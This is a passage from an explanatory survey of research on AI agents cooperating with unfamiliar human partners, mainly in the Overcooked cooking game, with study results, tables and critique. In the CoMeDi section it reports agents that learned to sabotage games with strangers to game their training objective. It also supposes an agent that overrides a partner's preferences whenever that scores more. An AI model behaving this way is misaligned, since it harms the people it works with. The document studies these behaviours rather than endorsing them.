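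People's willingness to adapt also makes the scores harder to interpret. A pair can score well because the person has learned to step aside, but the score doesn't show that she did all the adjusting. This adaptation helped the self-play and population agents most, since they had the most rigid habits. The human-aware agent had less to gain from it, and could not have learned to exploit it, because the clone it trained with never adapted.

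### One clone for everybody

The human-aware agent's gains seem to have depended on the quality of the clone. Carroll and colleagues suggest that poor clones explain its weaker results in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Still, the clones predicted people's actions in the user study much better than the self-play and population agents did, as cloned models later did in Minecraft.

But each kitchen had only one training clone, built from the pooled play of different people. Suppose half of them always go clockwise round the ring and the other half always go anticlockwise. The clone's choice depends only on the current situation, so when both directions are open, it picks each half the time. Over four such choices, it will go the same way every time in only one game in eight, while each person would do so in every game. An agent trained with this clone is therefore unlikely to learn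 that a person who went clockwise before will probably do so again. The agents in this study could not have used that pattern anyway, because their networks had no memory of earlier moves.

Testing an agent with a human proxy has similar limits. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared cloned players with the humans in the original recordings by how much of the cooking and delivering each player did, and found that the clones did not cover the full range of human play. An agent can therefore do well with the proxy and still be unprepared for many real people.

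Agents can fail even when their human partner does something ordinary. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) played in the simplest kitchen with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released, including the human-aware one. When a person left dishes on several counters, the agents sometimes stood in a corner or kept picking up an onion and putting it down again. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) tested agents trained with various human models in situations where the right response was obvious, such as taking over when a partner stops moving, and none scored above 65%.

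### Whether the human recordings mattered

Carroll and colleagues raise another possible explanation for their results. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so an agent that trains with it meets a wider variety of situations. That variety might have made the agent more robust, in which case it would not matter whether the clone resembled people.

They think this is unlikely for two reasons. First, training in a population should make an agent more robust, but the population agent still did badly with people. Second, planners can work out what to do in any situation, but the planner that expected an optimal partner still did badly with the proxy.

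The population is weak evidence, because it contained only three agents with the same network design, and they may have played in much the same way. The planners are better evidence, because a planner that could already handle unfamiliar situations still did better when it knew exactly how its partner would act. But this shows only the value of a perfect model, which nobody has of a real person, and in the same experiment an approximate model could do harm.

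A more direct test would use a training partner that is as random as the clone but doesn't resemble people. If an agent trained with that partner cooperated equally well with people, the human recordings would have been unnecessary. Carroll and colleagues instead proposed training a single agent to work in arbitrary kitchens. They thought it might then need more general ways of cooperating, perhaps the ones people use, and accepted that enough variety could recover most of the lost score. Jha and colleagues later trained agents this way, and Gessler and colleagues traced most failures of cooperation between separately trained agents in the five original kitchens to unfamiliar situations. This gives the rival explanation more weight than it had in 2019.

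## Training assistants to work with people they have not modelled

If the clone in the 2019 Overcooked experiment helped mainly by exposing the agent to more situations, an agent should learn just as well from varied partners that don't imitate anyone. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tested this idea with a method they called fictitious co-play, using a version of the game where the cooks make tomato soup.

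### Partners with different habits and skills

The researchers first trained 32 agents by self-play, each starting from different random network settings. The agents never played with one another, so they could settle on different habits, such as which side to take when two cooks pass. The researchers saved three versions of each agent: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. They then froze all 96 versions and trained a new agent with partners drawn from this pool, so only the new agent could adapt.

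The new agent's network has a memory, so it can infer its partner's type during a game. Suppose half the pool usually goes clockwise round a ring-shaped kitchen and half anticlockwise, and each partner keeps to its usual direction 90% of the time. After one observation of a partner going clockwise, the agent can predict with 82% probability that the partner will go clockwise the next time.

Strouse and colleagues also varied the pool to see what mattered. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game with three kinds of unfamiliar partner:

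| Partners in the training pool | Clone of human players | New self-play agents | Untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained only, with varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Three skill levels | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Three skill levels, with varied network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Including less skilled partners in the training pool produced most of the improvement. An agent trained only with experts has no practice with a partner who blocks its way. Varying the network design helped only when the pool lacked these weaker partners.

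The researchers then recruited 114 people online. Each played with agents from every training method in random order, and after every two games said which of the two partners they preferred. Fictitious co-play agents scored significantly higher than self-play agents and agents trained with a human clone, and people preferred them to both. Every participant played with every kind of agent, so a few unusually good players could not have skewed the results towards one method as easily as in the 2019 study. The clones were probably worse than they needed to be, though, because the researchers had only five recorded games per kitchen to divide between two clones, less than half as many as Carroll and colleagues had.

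Fictitious co-play still models people through its pool of training partners. It assumes that a person will play like an agent at some stage of learning the game. This assumption is richer than noisy rationality with an unknown β, because a half-trained agent makes the same mistakes repeatedly. But both assume that the person is trying to maximise the game's score.

### Partners who want something else

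In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Chao Yu and colleagues show what can happen when a person behaves unlike any of the partners an agent trained with. One of their kitchens accepts soups made from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are far from the pot. Every agent in the fictitious co-play pool learned to cook only onions, because that is the quickest way to score. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, an agent trained with this pool adds onions to it, and the mixture is worth nothing.

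Their alternative, hidden-utility self-play, gives some training partners preferences of their own:

hidden reward = w₁ · (onions picked up) + w₂ · (tomatoes picked up) + w₃ · (soups delivered) + …

The researchers draw the weights at random, so one partner might love tomatoes and another might like putting dishes on counters. Each learns to maximise its hidden reward alongside a teammate that maximises the game's score. Many sets of weights lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers keep the partners whose counts of these events differ most. The pool has 36 partners, half with hidden preferences and half trained on the ordinary score. A pool of 54 that included the near-duplicates produced a worse agent in two of the three kitchens tested.

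With a scripted player that put only tomatoes in the pot, the new agent averaged 278 points. Fictitious co-play and two similar methods averaged between 16 and 23. The researchers also recruited 60 volunteers and divided them among five kitchens. The volunteers played freely before the researchers asked them to aim for a high score, since people who are trying to score well may simply adapt to the AI's habits. The volunteers rated the new agent the most helpful. In the tomato kitchen, it correctly added an average of 1.41 tomatoes per game to pots that already contained some, which none of the other agents did. When people preferred onions, it scored about as well as the others. In the two simpler kitchens with only onions, it had no clear advantage.

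Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward function would produce it. This offers little reassurance, because a reward for doing exactly what a person does can explain any behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. Random weights on a short list of events may still not produce partners like real people. For example, the pool won't include someone who likes to take turns unless turn-taking is on the list. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that writing the list requires knowledge of the task and that training so many partners takes a lot of computation.

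The final agent is also trained on the game's score, not on what its partners want. The hidden weights only determine how those partners act. The agent therefore learns that someone who fetches tomatoes will probably fetch more, and it helps her because a finished tomato soup earns points. If there were a second pot, it would fill that one with onions whenever this scored more, however much she disliked them. Training with varied partners can prepare an agent for a person's habits and level of skill, but it doesn't make the agent serve her preferences.

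To change this, the researchers could reward the agent according to its partner's hidden weights, much as the Minecraft assistant trained on the blueprint that only the builder could see. The agent would then have to infer the weights from the partner's actions, and it would learn to do so from how the simulated partners act on what they want. If real people act on their wants differently, the agent could misread them.

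### Conventions that clash

Two agents can behave differently in ways that don't matter to a partner. In a cooking game, one may walk to the pot by the left-hand route and the other by the right, while each leaves the serving to its partner. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, measure difference by cross-play, the score that players from separately trained pairs get when they play together. If the score is high, the two conventions are compatible and only one of them needs to be in the pool of training partners.

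Their method, CoMeDi, builds up the pool one convention at a time. Each new convention π maximises

J(π, π) − a · J(π, π*) + b · J_mix(π, π*)

where J(π, π) is its score with itself, π* is the earlier convention it works best with, and a and b are weights. Using only the first two terms encourages sabotage. One player puts a plate somewhere odd at the start of a game, and a partner with the same convention picks it up. If the plate stays where it is, the first player knows that it has a stranger for a partner, and it ruins the game to keep the cross-play score low.

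The third term, mixed play, removes the advantage of this trick. A game begins with a random mixture of moves from the two conventions, then switches without warning to ordinary self-play, where both players need a good score. An agent that gets no response to the plate can therefore no longer infer that sabotage will be rewarded. In a simple game where two players try to meet on a balance beam, agents trained without mixed play stepped off the beam in 16% of cross-play games. With a moderate weight on mixed play, they never did, and they got a perfect score with their own partners. With too much weight, the second convention began to resemble the first.

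In a study of 25 people playing in the ring-shaped kitchen, the CoMeDi agent averaged 3.68, compared with 2.08 for self-play and 2.48 for the version without mixed play. An expert human partner averaged 3.25, a difference from CoMeDi that was only just statistically significant (p = .045). The study didn't include a fictitious co-play agent, so it doesn't show which method of varying the partners is better.

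The researchers checked which of their eight conventions each person was closest to when playing with CoMeDi. Twenty of the 25 people were closest to the first, which plain self-play had found. Yet the self-play agent had the lowest score, so knowing the most popular convention was evidently not enough. Nobody followed a single convention all the time, and the CoMeDi agent had learned what to do when a partner departed from one.

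### One partner, many kitchens

Jha and colleagues went back to self-play with a single partner and varied the kitchen. Their program can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens where it is possible to make soup, and the agent trains in a constantly changing selection of them.

A smaller game illustrates the idea. Two players start on opposite sides of a grid and have to reach different green squares. Self-play in one fixed layout produces a rule such as "red goes up and blue goes down", which fails with a partner who learned the opposite. An agent trained with varied partners can learn to take whichever square the other player leaves free, but it fails when the squares are moved. When the squares and starting positions change every game, a fixed rule about going up fails even when an agent plays with a copy of itself. The agent has to respond to where the squares are and where its partner is heading,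 which also works with new partners. In a layout missing from its training, an agent trained this way earned 0.931 of the maximum reward with new partners, while a player that responded perfectly would have earned 0.955.

In Overcooked, Jha and colleagues report that people scored higher with this agent than with agents trained on a population of partners, and rated it above every other agent in the study. The claim about scores covers only the population-trained agents, so people may have scored equally well with some other agent. An earlier study by Ruhdorfer and colleagues also varied the kitchens, but its agents cooperated poorly with new partners in unfamiliar ones. Jha and colleagues point out that some of the kitchens in that study were impossible to complete. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) describes a similar approach with 6,000 generated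 kitchens, evaluated with a simulated human partner.

Varying the kitchen has the same limitation as varying the partner's skill. The reward is the same in every kitchen, so the agent learns to make soup with almost anyone but never trains with a partner who wants something else.

### Helping each side predict the other

A small amount of human data can be added to a simulated pool. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), a generative model first learns from simulated players to produce new training partners. Further training on 20 to 50 recordings of people then makes those partners behave more like people. This method relies less on the recordings than behaviour cloning does, because they only adjust a model that can already play.

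The person could also use a model of the machine. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict an agent's next few moves and showed the predictions on the screen as arrows. They report that with the arrows, people worked better with both self-play and fictitious co-play agents and were more aware of what their partner would do next. An agent is much easier to model than a person, since researchers can record as many of its games as they like. But the person still has to do the adapting. If the agent is about to put an onion in her tomato soup, she can see that from the arrows, but she has to act first to prevent it.

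### Language models as partners

Language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, so they may already have learned many of the conventions people use. In that sense they model people in general, although nobody has fitted them to the person they are working with.

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models on Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points out of 25, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. Scores fell by 1.2 to 3.7 points when the models had to track what each player knew instead of getting this information from the game program. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

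The results with mixed teams are more relevant to cooperation with strangers. Specialised Hanabi programs score about 24 in two-player games with copies of themselves but do far worse with unfamiliar partners. Among the language models, teams made up entirely of OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 11.3, and teams of xAI's Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9. Replacing one o4-mini player with Grok 3 Mini raised the team's score by about 1.7, so the two models could at least work together. This result covers only one pair of models and no human players, and the models may be compatible because they were trained on similar text.

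Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, tested a language model with people. A person and a robot build a structure from nine coloured pieces, and each has a drawing of how the structure should look from their own side. The robot's language model considers four candidates for the person's drawing. For each one, it predicts what she would plausibly do and compares that with what she has done. The inference is the same as in Baker and colleagues' mazes, except that the language model's predictions replace the noisy-rationality formula, so the robot doesn't have to solve a separate planning problem for every drawing. A conventional program rejects physically impossible moves.

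Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot:

| Robot | Average steps | Students who finished | Trust score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that infers the person's drawing | 5.2 | 5 | 84.9 |
| Language model without this inference | 6.4 | 5 | 81.1 |
| Policy trained by self-play | 10.2 | 1 | 57.1 |

The average trust score beforehand was 68.6. Four of the five students gave up on the self-play robot in frustration, so its average number of steps includes unfinished attempts.

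In simulation, two self-play robots had finished every time, in an average of 5 steps, but a self-play robot worked badly with people, as in Overcooked. Two language-model players finished only 60% of the time and averaged 12 steps, yet every student paired with one finished, in about half as many steps. The students may have done much of the coordinating. They could also discuss the plan aloud with the language-model robots, which probably explains part of the difference in trust. With only five students, the difference of 1.2 steps between the two language-model robots is too small to show that inferring the person's drawing helped.

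### Keeping the person's options open

A helper could also avoid inferring a goal and try to increase what the person is able to do. The usual measure of this is empowerment:

E(s) = max_p(a) I(A; S′)

A is what the person does from state s, and S′ is the state that results. I is their mutual information, which measures how much her choice of action determines the result. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. If every action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach.

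Suppose the friend has eggs in a bowl and can make an omelette, scrambled eggs, pancakes or waffles. Her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the frying pan is dirty and she has no time to wash it, she can make only waffles, and her empowerment is 0. A helper can restore her empowerment to 2 bits by washing the pan, without knowing what she wants to eat. If the helper then pours flour into the eggs, only pancakes and waffles remain, and her empowerment falls to 1 bit.

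In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed that assistants could help people by increasing their empowerment, which is how much their actions can influence later states. Empowerment is hard to compute when states vary continuously, so they used a rougher measure, the spread of outcomes when a simulated person acts at random. They tested it with people playing Lunar Lander. A lander that is level and under control can still reach many places, so a helper can steady it without knowing where the player wants to land. In 2024, Vivek Myers and colleagues developed a way to estimate empowerment from experience, which made the approach practical in larger environments such as Overcooked.

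In 2025, Evan Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied the idea to language models that help programmers. Their assistant completes the code for as long as it can confidently predict what comes next, then stops and leaves the next decision to the programmer. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a comparison assistant 78% of the time. The assistant needs an accurate model of what programmers usually write, even though it doesn't infer what the program is for.

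The number of options depends on how the designer describes the world. If the description records a teaspoon's exact position, and there are a thousand possible positions, handing the friend a teaspoon adds about 10 bits, while washing the pan adds only 2. The designer has to decide which differences matter to the friend, which requires some of the preference inference the method was meant to avoid.

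People sometimes want fewer options. Someone who takes a longer road to avoid a doughnut shop wants the doughnuts out of reach, but a helper that maximises her empowerment would bring some home to give her the option of eating them. Empowering one person can also take control away from others, as when one member of a shared house is given full control of the heating.

Most tasks also use up options. Once the friend has fried the eggs, she can't turn them into waffles. A helper in an assistance game would weigh this loss against the benefit of making progress on breakfast. If adding the flour now would save her a minute, worth 1, and adding it wrongly would lose her the dish she wanted, worth 10, the helper should add it once it is more than 91% sure she wants pancakes or waffles. A helper that only maximised her empowerment would leave the eggs alone even if she had just asked for pancakes.
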